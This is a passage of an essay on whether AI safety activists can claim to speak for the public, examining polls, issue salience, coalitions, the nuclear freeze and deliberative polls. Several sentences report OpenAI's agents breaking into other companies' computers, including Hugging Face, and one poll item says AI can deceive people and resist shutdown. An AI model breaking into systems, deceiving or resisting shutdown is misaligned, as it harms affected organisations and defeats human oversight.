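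Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) helps separate dislike of AI from dislike of data centers. Of the 1,012 likely voters surveyed, 62% opposed building a data center near them "to power artificial intelligence", and 53% opposed one to power digital services such as searches and video streaming. Most of the opposition would therefore remain if the data center had nothing to do with AI. After voters read several arguments in favor of data centers, opposition fell to 58% and 48%, so the gap remained. Respondents saw the two items in the same grid, which may have encouraged them to draw a distinction, and some may have assumed that any new data center would end up running AI.

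Exit polls from the November midterms also found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But "more harm than good" could refer to any worry on the list. Talking Points Memo describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as "two distinct channels of opposition", which fits the evidence better than treating one as an expression of the other. An activist can cite the data-center votes as a sign that people are ready to act against the AI industry, but not as votes about superintelligence.

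### One policy, two reasons

Activists could concede all this and argue that reasons don't matter. Their argument would run as follows:

1. A person supports a policy for reason A.
2. An activist supports the same policy for reason B.
3. Someone may speak for another person on a policy if they both support it.
4. So the activist may speak for that person on that policy.

Elections lend some support to the third step. A ballot records which candidate a voter chose but not why, and a senator whose supporters had many different reasons is still their senator. Coalitions work the same way, and few would form if their members had to agree on first principles.

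The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this kind of cooperation in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that judges, and citizens in a diverse society, can often agree on a particular result while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because she thinks people have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements let people live together and show each other respect, since nobody has to give up a deep conviction to reach one.

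Sunstein's defense covers less of the AI debate than activists might hope, because it depends on agreement about a particular result. He contrasted this with agreement on a general principle among people who disagree about what it requires, as when everyone favors equality but not the same laws. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast resemble the people who all favor equality. They share a general judgment but would presumably disagree about whether it calls for a ban on superintelligence, a tax on automation or an age limit on chatbots. An activist who wants to rely on Sunstein's argument needs people who support her actual proposal, such as respondents who backed the Sanders–Casar bill.

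### The truck driver

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his "No. 1 concern" with AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. Suppose another driver with the same concern tells one pollster that AI is moving too fast and another that he supports a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. An activist then counts him among the people who want superintelligence banned, although his main concern is jobs.

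The activist is right to count the truck driver as a supporter of the bill, but the ban would probably not save his job. It would apply only to superintelligence, and a narrower system could drive a truck without outdoing humans at almost every mental task. The pause might delay his replacement if driving software came to depend on large new models, but it would end once the government had written its safety rules. If he supports the bill only because he thinks it will keep him at work, he has misunderstood it, and the activist has a reason to correct him before she cites him.

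The two would differ more sharply if the technology turned out to be safe. If developers built a superhuman system, showed that it stays under control, and used it to run every truck in the country, an activist whose only concern was catastrophe would have no further objection. The driver would object more than ever, because the system would replace him. The Future of Life Institute's condition of "strong public buy-in" would serve him better than a demand that ends when experts agree the technology is safe, because he could go on objecting for his own reasons.

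Congress could also give the driver what he wants, and the activist almost nothing, by requiring a human driver in every truck. An opponent of the bill could break up the coalition by offering drivers that protection in return for dropping the ban.

The comparison with elections fails here because a senator's supporters authorize her to make decisions they haven't foreseen, and they can vote her out if they dislike the results. The activist has only the driver's answer about one bill. Legislators rewrite bills, and the driver's reasons for his answer determine which changes he would consider improvements. If a committee dropped the pause and kept the ban, the activist might call it a victory, even though the driver had lost the only part that could have helped him.

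So the third step of the argument is too broad. If an activist and the driver support the same measure, she may cite his support, provided she doesn't attribute her own reason to him. Their shared support isn't enough for her to negotiate for him or say what he would accept instead. She might reply that she is serving his interests whatever he thinks, because extinction would also cost him his job. That may be true, but it would be just as true if he opposed the measure, so it gives her no reason to cite his support.

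### Whose problems the groups work on

Differences like these also arise among people who have joined an organization. The political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American advocacy organizations that represent women, racial minorities and people on low incomes for her book *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007). She found that the organizations were considerably more active on issues affecting their better-off members than on those affecting members who were disadvantaged in more than one way. Women's groups, for example, put more effort into affirmative action in higher education than into welfare, which mattered most to poor women.

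Many of the officers Strolovitch interviewed were sincerely committed to their poorest members. But they tended to describe the problems of the disadvantaged as narrow and those of the advantaged as common to everyone, even when the problems of the advantaged affected no more people. Her remedy, which she calls affirmative advocacy, is for groups to put extra effort into the issues they would otherwise neglect.

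Activists could easily make a similar mistake about AI. They might treat extinction as the common problem and truck drivers' jobs as a special interest, although many more people see a high risk to jobs than a high risk of extinction. People who work full-time on AI safety are also unlikely to be truck drivers. But extinction would affect everyone, including poor members, in a way that affirmative action in universities does not. Strolovitch's organizations also claimed to represent whole groups of people, while ControlAI was founded to address one danger. People don't expect such a group to campaign on its supporters' other concerns, just as they don't expect a cancer charity to campaign on housing.

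The criticism applies when a group cites people's support but does no work on their problems. ControlAI mostly avoids it by seeking supporters who share its specific fear, although that leaves it with fewer supporters to cite. PauseAI is more open to the criticism, because its leaders list labor and art among its marchers' concerns while its central proposal is about dangerous models. Broader alliances with trade unions could help if the unions have a say in the demands instead of only endorsing them.

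### What people mean by human control

Activists have a stronger reply than the argument about reasons. They can say that they don't need to rely on anyone's worry about jobs, because the wish to keep AI under human control is itself about as widespread as any opinion on AI. The 81% in the AP-NORC poll is direct evidence for this. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports further support from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. About as many worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

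The reply rebuts the claim that activists invented the public's concern with control, but it is less clear that the public means what activists mean. For an AI safety activist, losing control means that people can no longer correct or shut down a powerful system. Many Americans may instead be thinking of a machine making decisions that a person should make. The Rutgers University survey found that 34% would let AI assist with hiring if it didn't make the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people seem to draw the line at "unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives". In the poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81% wanted both a human and AI to read their medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate, and hardly any of them can have been worried that people would be unable to shut the AI down.

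The Foundation for American Innovation's pollster thinks control also connects the economic worries to the others. Workers want to decide what they do and to benefit from it, and they fear that with AI, companies and employers will make those decisions instead. On this view, the truck driver and the activist both object to other people's machines making their decisions for them. This seems partly right, and it would give activists an honest way to address the driver. But a union contract could give him that kind of control without doing anything about superintelligence.

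The meanings overlap. A system that resists shutdown is also making unsupervised decisions, and someone who wants a person to make the final decision on parole would be unlikely to accept a system that nobody can overrule. After a summer of news about OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' computers, some of AP-NORC's respondents surely had that kind of control in mind. The AI Policy Institute's question about a guaranteed off switch is better evidence, because activists want such a switch and 86% of voters wanted it too. On that demand, an activist can say that voters share the worry as well as the policy. But a reliable off switch would not keep a truck driver from losing work to a driverless truck.

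## Whether a low-priority opinion can be voiced with urgency

A voter can share an activist's worry about AI, and even support her policy, while caring much less about the issue. Activists describe AI as an emergency, but most voters in the November 2026 midterms were thinking about the economy or the state of democracy. Critics can therefore complain that activists overstate the urgency of the majority's opinion, even when they report its content accurately.

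This complaint is about salience, or how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Pollsters measure salience in three main ways, and the results for AI range from about 1% to more than half.

### Three ways to measure salience

Gallup has long asked Americans, without suggesting any answers, what they think is "the most important problem facing this country today". In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. When Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, that share rounded to zero, so at most about half a dozen people gave such an answer.

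An unprompted question shows what is at the front of people's minds, but it can undercount concern about AI. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may answer "jobs", and Gallup would presumably count her under unemployment. The word "today" also discourages answers about dangers that are mostly in the future, and activists most fear a kind of system that nobody has built yet. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien raised a more general problem in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005). A person can consider an issue very important without thinking it is currently a problem, as many people do with national defense in peacetime.

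But AI also did poorly when the Pew Research Center asked voters an open-ended question about what they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, according to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026). Government ethics came second with 9%, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, so AI can't have had more than 9%.

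Pollsters can also have people pick one issue from a list. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48% of likely voters chose the economy as the most important issue, 17% chose immigration and 11% chose healthcare. National security, education, taxes, climate change and energy took another 19% combined, which leaves about 5% for AI and everything else. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy or the state of democracy the top issue facing the country. These questions record only a voter's first priority, so someone whose second concern is AI counts the same as someone who never thinks about it.

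AI scores highest as a priority when people rate each issue separately. In October 2026, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, tied with gun policy and the size of the federal government. Voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight issues.

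| Measure | Economy | Healthcare | Environment and climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named unprompted (Gallup, September 2026) | 31% | 3% | 1% | About 1% |
| Picked as the single top issue (Rasmussen Reports, 2026) | 48% | 11% | 2% | 5% at most |
| Rated very important to one's vote (Pew Research Center, October 2026) | 84% | 68% | 41% | 44% |

The environment has almost the same profile as AI, and hardly anyone names healthcare unprompted, although two-thirds of voters rate it very important. The federal deficit is an even better comparison, because it is also a danger that experts warn about but few people feel. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans called the deficit a very big problem in April. In September only 2% named it to Gallup. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 13% of registered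 voters put the national debt and government spending among their top three issues in October. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that people feel price rises immediately, while debt is more abstract: "People don't think about them in their daily lives." Superintelligence is surely even more abstract than debt.

### What the midterm polls measured

In the exit polls of November 2026, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. The combined figure was about nine in ten for each of the cost of living and corruption, according to CBS News (2026). A politician who saw only those results would conclude that AI was a second-tier issue that still mattered to more than half of voters.

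But the exit polls joined AI to data centers, so they can't show how many voters were thinking about AI itself. Someone who opposed a data center because of her electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone who feared superintelligence. CBS News's own account of the result calls the item simply "AI data centers". Data centers affect votes more directly than AI in general does. When the Pew Research Center asked about them separately, 61% of registered voters said they disliked political leaders who supported building one nearby, including 43% who disliked them a lot. Only 8% liked such leaders. The 56% in the exit polls is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of voters who gave real weight to AI, and the share who gave weight to losing control of it was probably far lower.

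Gallup's pre-election ranking is less informative about AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) ranks the economy, healthcare and the Iran war highest. UA.News's *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that half of registered voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, the same share as for healthcare, and 47% said so of the war. Climate change came last of 11 topics at 29%. UA.News doesn't mention AI. If AI was one of the 11, at least 29% of voters must have called it extremely important; otherwise, the ranking doesn't measure how much voters cared about it.

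The issues that pollsters ask about give some idea of how AI has risen as a political issue. The Pew Research Center left AI out of the ten issues it asked voters to rate before the 2024 presidential election, and out of the 13 national problems in its April 2026 survey. By that autumn, Pew had included AI among 16 election issues, and a September poll by Emerson placed AI regulation among the main factors in voters' decisions, alongside jobs, tariffs and gas prices, as Kauno diena reports. Pollsters probably wouldn't have started asking about AI if candidates and voters had been ignoring it.

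The rise is much harder to see in people's unprompted answers. Gallup's technology category rose from under half a percent in July to 1% in August and September, but it had also reached 1% in April. Opinions of AI have changed much more. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. People can evidently come to see a technology as harmful without making it a priority.

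### Whether urgency misstates the majority

The critics' objection can be set out as an argument:

1. An opinion about a public issue includes how high a priority the issue is.
2. Most people give AI a lower priority than several other issues.
3. An activist who presents their opinion as urgent gives it a higher priority than they do.
4. So she misstates their opinion.

The claim that an opinion includes how much priority people give it is only sometimes true. Suppose most residents of a street would like the town to repaint a pedestrian crossing, though few of them think about it often. A neighbor who tells the council that residents want the crossing repainted reports their opinion correctly, but she would misreport it if she said they were desperate to have it repainted. A speaker can report what people want without saying how badly they want it.

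A campaigner may still mislead a legislator by leaving out how low a priority the issue is for voters. Legislators have limited time, so one who is told what voters want is likely to take it as advice about what to work on. If the campaigner knows that those voters would rather he worked on grocery prices, she shouldn't let him think otherwise. Citing a truck driver's support for a bill without mentioning that his concern is jobs raises a similar problem.

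Most people give AI a lower priority than several other issues on every measure, including the exit polls, where data centers helped raise its rank. But people can rank an issue low and still think it is important, and someone must have put AI eleventh while also calling it very important. Congress can also pass more than one law in a session. And an issue can fall in the ranking without anyone caring less about it, because concern about other issues can rise. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43% in January 2026 to 74% in October, after the war with Iran began. In the same October survey, half of the public was very concerned about AI's role in the economy. An activist could accurately cite that figure even if concern about gas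 prices had pushed AI down the ranking.

How much an issue matters to someone's vote also depends on the candidates. A voter who cares a great deal about AI has no reason to base her vote on it if both candidates in her district take the same position or neither has one. She might then truthfully tell a pollster that AI was a minor factor.

Whether urgency raises an opinion's priority depends on whether "urgent" means that the issue is important or that time is short. Most people would rank their mortgage above their passport, but someone who flies on Friday has to renew the passport first. Activists mainly mean that time is short. They think a law passed after someone builds an uncontrollable system would be useless, however highly the public ranked AI by then. The 64% who say AI is developing too fast also have a vague view about timing, but they haven't said how soon anyone must act.

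The objection therefore holds against an activist who says that the public is demanding immediate action, but not against one who says that most voters support her bill, that few will choose a candidate because of it, and that she herself thinks it can't wait. The second activist has to defend her own sense of urgency with evidence about the technology. Her claim is less stirring, but a legislator who checked the polls would find nothing that contradicts it.

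### Who decides what matters

Activists can also question where the public's priorities come from. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that a country's politics has room for only a few of its many possible conflicts at once. Parties and interest groups compete over which ones get the public's attention. "Organization is the mobilization of bias", he wrote, meaning that political institutions let some issues in and keep others out. On this view, voters rank only the issues that parties present to them, so it is unfair to treat the ranking as their own free judgment.

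Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Political scientists at the time studied power mostly by seeing who won when officials made contested decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also use power to keep a question from coming up for decision. They imagined a professor who is angry about a university policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then stays silent. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, or think that nobody would support him. Someone who studied only the votes would conclude that the policy had no opponents.

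There is good evidence that the news affects people's priorities. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) had New Haven residents watch a newscast daily for a week, and secretly added stories about weaknesses in American defense to some of the broadcasts. Among those who saw these stories, defense rose from sixth to second in their ranking of national problems. Events have larger effects. In the month after the September 11, 2001 attacks, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, and by August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). If the low ranking of AI only means that nothing terrible has happened yet, it is a poor reason to wait, since the activists are trying to prevent exactly that.

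Party competition may be having a similar effect on AI. The Pew Research Center found that 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. CBS News reports that several Democrats, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had made data centers central to their campaigns. But Democratic voters rated most issues as more important than Republican voters did this year, by about 13 points on average across Pew's list, so the parties' campaigns on AI can explain only part of the 20-point gap.

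The argument from Schattschneider and from Bachrach and Baratz also has a weakness, because it could excuse any unpopular cause. Someone who campaigns to abolish daylight saving time could also say that the parties keep the issue off the agenda. To be persuasive, the argument needs evidence that somebody kept the issue out. There is some evidence of this for AI, such as the industry's efforts to defeat candidates who want regulation. But AI was in the news in 2026, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After a summer of such coverage, 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Silence from parties and journalists therefore explains the public's low ranking of the issue less well now than it did in 2023.

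Even where the argument works, it shows only that people might have ranked AI higher under different conditions. An activist can use it to justify trying to make AI a higher public priority, or to answer a legislator who treats a low ranking as permission to do nothing, but she can't use it to claim that the public already considers AI urgent.

### Leaving urgent work to others

One can also accept the public's ranking and deny that it counts against the activists. People leave much urgent work to others who care about it more. Hardly anyone would name air traffic control as the country's most important problem, but passengers still expect controllers to treat it as urgent. People divide political attention in the same way. Converse, whose interviews cast doubt on how many people have settled opinions, thought that the public consists partly of "issue publics", small groups that each follow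 the few subjects they care about. If each group had to wait until everyone ranked its subject first, no group could ever speak.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it explains how a person could sincerely support a campaign without ever attending a march. But passengers know that controllers exist and expect them to do the job, whereas most voters have never asked anyone to campaign on AI for them. A low ranking may mean "I trust someone else to deal with this" or "this isn't worth much trouble". Those attitudes give an activist very different support, and none of the three measures of salience distinguishes them.

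In the polls on regulation, most people still wanted rules after pollsters mentioned the drawbacks. This is weak evidence of commitment, because respondents gave up nothing by saying so. Still, it suggests that many people who don't rank AI as their first priority would accept some sacrifice to have it regulated. The drawbacks gave anyone who thought the issue wasn't worth any trouble an easy excuse to say no.

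### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is the hardest case for the view that a large majority will get its way. *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1980), a short document by the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg, started the campaign by asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple and mutual, much like PauseAI's proposal for a treaty. Polls regularly found about three-quarters of Americans in favor, but support dropped sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or keep an advantage.

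The freeze movement also had crowds and votes, which AI safety activists lack. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. Wisconsin's voters approved a freeze resolution that September, and in November voters in eight of the nine other states with one on the ballot did the same, with only Arizona's rejecting it. Across these states, about 60% of those voting on the question supported a freeze. In California, where the Reagan administration campaigned against the measure, it passed with 52%.

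Congress responded without committing itself to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected a freeze in the autumn. Senator Alan Cranston ran for the Democratic presidential nomination with the freeze as his main issue and dropped out after the New Hampshire primary.

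In the 1984 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze and President Reagan opposed it. Reagan won 49 states and 59% of the vote. If three-quarters of voters supported the freeze, as the polls suggested, then at least 34% of voters, more than half of Reagan's supporters, favored the freeze and voted for him anyway. Those two choices could be consistent. The economy was growing quickly, and Reagan had begun to argue that a freeze was too modest because he wanted to reduce nuclear arsenals. He had opened talks with the Soviet Union on reductions in 1982. A voter who wanted less danger of nuclear war, and wasn't strongly attached to one way of achieving it, could believe that Reagan offered that too.

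The majority for a freeze was real. In a referendum, voters consider one question by itself, and most of them said yes to the freeze. Two years later they had to choose between candidates who differed on taxes, defense, welfare and much else, and for many of them the freeze didn't decide the choice. The subject was also prominent, since fear of war was a common answer to Gallup's unprompted question in those years. AI has never been a common answer. If nuclear weapons didn't decide many people's votes at the height of the Cold War, activists shouldn't expect AI to do so just because polls favor their position.

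The freeze movement may nevertheless have changed policy. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that the movement helped push the Reagan administration into arms talks earlier than planned. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. Other scholars give more of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, and the causes are hard to separate. If Knopf is right, politicians took the majority seriously even though it didn't decide elections. As V. O. Key's theory of latent opinion would predict, they may have worried that someday it could.

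A majority that doesn't vote on an issue is easy to satisfy with something weaker than it asked for. Few of the people who wanted a freeze would have noticed that the House resolution wasn't binding. Voters who want AI under control may likewise be content with the companies' promise to police themselves, or with a safety law that can't be enforced. This is a practical reason for organizations like ControlAI to prefer a smaller number of committed supporters. Activists may be able to cite polls showing that most of a legislator's constituents agree with them. But because those polls measure preferences rather than how people will vote, activists can't honestly use them to claim that the legislator will lose their seat by opposing the policy.

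The exit polls come closer to supporting such a prediction, because they asked about votes. If the 23% who called AI and data centers crucial had all been thinking of superintelligence, they could easily have decided a close Senate race. As it is, a candidate could probably win over many of them by promising to keep data centers out of the county.

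## Speaking for what people would think if they knew more

Activists can answer an unfavorable poll by saying that the respondents don't know enough yet. Evitable's founder, for example, thinks people don't realize how bad the situation is. On this view, a voter who prefers safety standards to a ban, or who cares more about gas prices, would change her mind if she knew what activists know. An activist could then claim to speak for her considered opinion, the one she would hold after learning about the issue and hearing the opposing arguments.

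AI companies can likewise argue that people would fear AI less if they understood it better. Ordinary polls can't settle which side is right, because both are making claims about what people would think if they knew more.

### Burke's appeal to later opinions

Edmund Burke made a similar claim in 1780. As a member of Parliament for Bristol, he had supported freer trade for Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many of his constituents opposed. In his *Speech at Bristol Previous to the Election*, he told them he looked to their opinions, but to "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence". He persuaded too few of them and withdrew from the contest a few days later.

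Burke later wrote about people who had no vote at all. In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe* (1792) he described "virtual representation", in which someone acts in the name of people who didn't choose him but whose interests, feelings and desires he shares. British politicians had used the term in the 1760s to defend taxing the American colonies, which elected nobody to Parliament. The colonists replied that their interests conflicted with Parliament's, since money raised in America was money Parliament didn't have to raise at home. Burke was arguing that some Irish Catholics should get the vote, because the Protestants who governed them had little sympathy with them. He thought virtual representation couldn't last long without some actual representation to support it.

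AI safety activists share the public's interest in survival, but that doesn't show people would agree with them. The claim that people would agree if they knew more is a prediction, and it can be wrong.

### Fishkin's test

In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll, a way to test predictions about what people would think if they knew more. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how chatbots influence their users' views, describes the poll's goal as revealing what a representative sample of the public would think with the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Most people have little reason to study policy, because one voice among millions hardly affects the result. Fishkin told democracy.community that his method overcomes this "rational ignorance" by giving each person one voice in a group of ten.

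The organizers survey a random sample and invite some of its members to deliberate. The participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the survey again. In the better designs, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating.

The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a pause rises from 40% to 55% among participants, but an AI accident makes the news that week and support in the control group rises from 40% to 48%. The effect of deliberating is the 15-point rise among participants minus the 8-point rise in the control group, or 7 points, but without the control group the organizers would have reported all 15.

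*DeliberationBench* reports that participants in deliberative polls often change their minds substantially and measurably improve their factual knowledge. It also reports that partisans can move closer together on complex policy questions. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result is a hypothetical public will rather than the actual one, and that participants still choose from options someone else wrote.

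### A talk at Harvard

The most striking recent evidence that people come to agree with activists comes from a public talk rather than a deliberative poll. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligence. The audience answered the same questions before and after the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

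The change was smaller than those figures suggest. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, which counts as 20 points even if few people changed their answers. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

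The audience was also very unlike the public. About 180 people chose to attend an evening talk on a book with an alarming title. The organizers had advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and a bookstore's mailing list. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

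People who give up an evening to hear an argument are probably more open to it than people who stay at home, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the others would react. Weighting by age or education couldn't correct for this difference. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the effect of the talk.

The event also had no control group and no opposing expert. Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated, raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, but Soares, a co-author of the study, was the only invited speaker. The study lists most of these limitations, including that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk.

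Another of the study's results counts against the idea that knowledge leads to agreement. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate after the talk and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. If learning the arguments generally makes people worry more, the people most familiar with them should have arrived more worried, but familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. Ten experts are too few to prove much, and newcomers who attend such a talk may already be unusually worried. Still, the study is better evidence of how an hour-long talk can change people's estimates than of what informed people think.

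### People who already know more

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette divided respondents by how well they could judge what AI can already do. Of the 24% who got at least 12 of 16 items right, 72% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until developers could show it was safe and controllable. Of the 15% who got seven or fewer right, 49% thought so.

This seems to help the activists' case, but the quiz may partly measure worry. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown, and fewer than half got either item right. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to guess both correctly.

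Low scorers also responded less strongly to the arguments on both sides. Among them, 48% considered potential human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers. Similarly, 68% of low scorers and 91% of high scorers considered curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI. Perhaps many low scorers had weaker opinions about AI or paid less attention to the survey. They were also younger and less educated on average, so something other than knowledge may explain the difference between the groups.

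People who *said* they knew a lot about AI answered more like the low scorers. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. These people generally supported regulation too, but were more open to a role for technology companies. An activist could say they overrate their knowledge or have a stake in the industry. A company could reply they understand AI better than a quiz can measure. Either way, the poll compares different people at one moment, so it can't show how the low scorers would answer if they learned more.

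Even if knowledge makes people more cautious, it may not lead them to support a pause. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for low scorers and for people who said they knew nothing about AI. High scorers ranked regulation like that for pharmaceuticals first, and a pause wasn't in their top three. These are only rankings, so as many high scorers as low scorers may have supported a pause. Still, the rankings give PauseAI no reason to think that informed voters would prefer its policy to regulation.

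### What people concluded after deliberating about AI

In three exercises that measured a change in opinion, people became more favorable to AI after learning about it. Meta held the largest in October 2023 with the Behavioral Insights Team and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated for a weekend, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Participants also learned about problems, and agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both the United States and Spain.

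Those figures don't subtract changes in the control group, and participants in this forum were also partly self-selected. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels to find the 1,545 who finished. The organizers drew the control group from the same pool of interested people, which makes the comparison much fairer than any comparison possible at Harvard. But 74% of the control group completed the study, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate, so the people who spent a weekend deliberating may still have been unusual.

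Fishkin and colleagues found similar results in a controlled deliberative poll on government use of AI. Participants considered using AI to place refugees, help people on welfare into work, and decide parole, and they became more supportive after learning about each case, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The third exercise was a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its 40 participants met for four days and on average reported a more favorable view of AI at the end.

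Meta's discussions don't show that people worry out of ignorance. Participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether a chatbot should say that it isn't human and whether people should be allowed to use one for romance. Nobody asked them whether companies should build superintelligence. Someone could leave the discussions thinking chatbots are useful and still want superintelligence banned.

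Other exercises had similarly limited agendas. The 40 randomly selected members of the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Brookings dates to October 2023, heard about systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data, as its organizer describes in Zhang (2024), *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. Despite the assembly's name, these topics did not include catastrophe. Most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll from October 2025 in which 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing.

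A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organize the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards such as asking the user to approve an action. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed a different kind of risk, which user approval wouldn't have prevented.

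Belgium gave its citizens a broader subject, the evolution of AI in Europe. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people spent three weekends on it, Davies (2024) reports in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*. He found that many of their nine key messages matched those of a People's Panel on AI that his organization had held in November 2023. In *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Belgian Presidency of the EU concedes "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. But the Belgian Foreign Ministry says in *Citizen's panel on AI issues* that the messages call for a "responsible, ambitious and beneficial approach", which is very different from a pause.

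The Swiss assembly is more revealing because its members chose their own issues. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 63% of the 734 people who answered a survey beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members came from those 734 people. After two weekends, they settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labeling of human creations, and responsible use. Loss of control wasn't one of them, although the members' preamble asked for limits on AI's autonomous decision-making and warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

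This is some evidence that people who learn more about AI don't automatically reach the activists' priorities, but its strength depends on what they learned. According to the EPFL AI Center, one of its professors gave the opening lecture, which covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, and open models. The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL, the university that hosted them, as an example of a recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the lecture and the setting could have shaped their proposals without anyone pushing them, because people naturally work with the problems and institutions they have just heard about.

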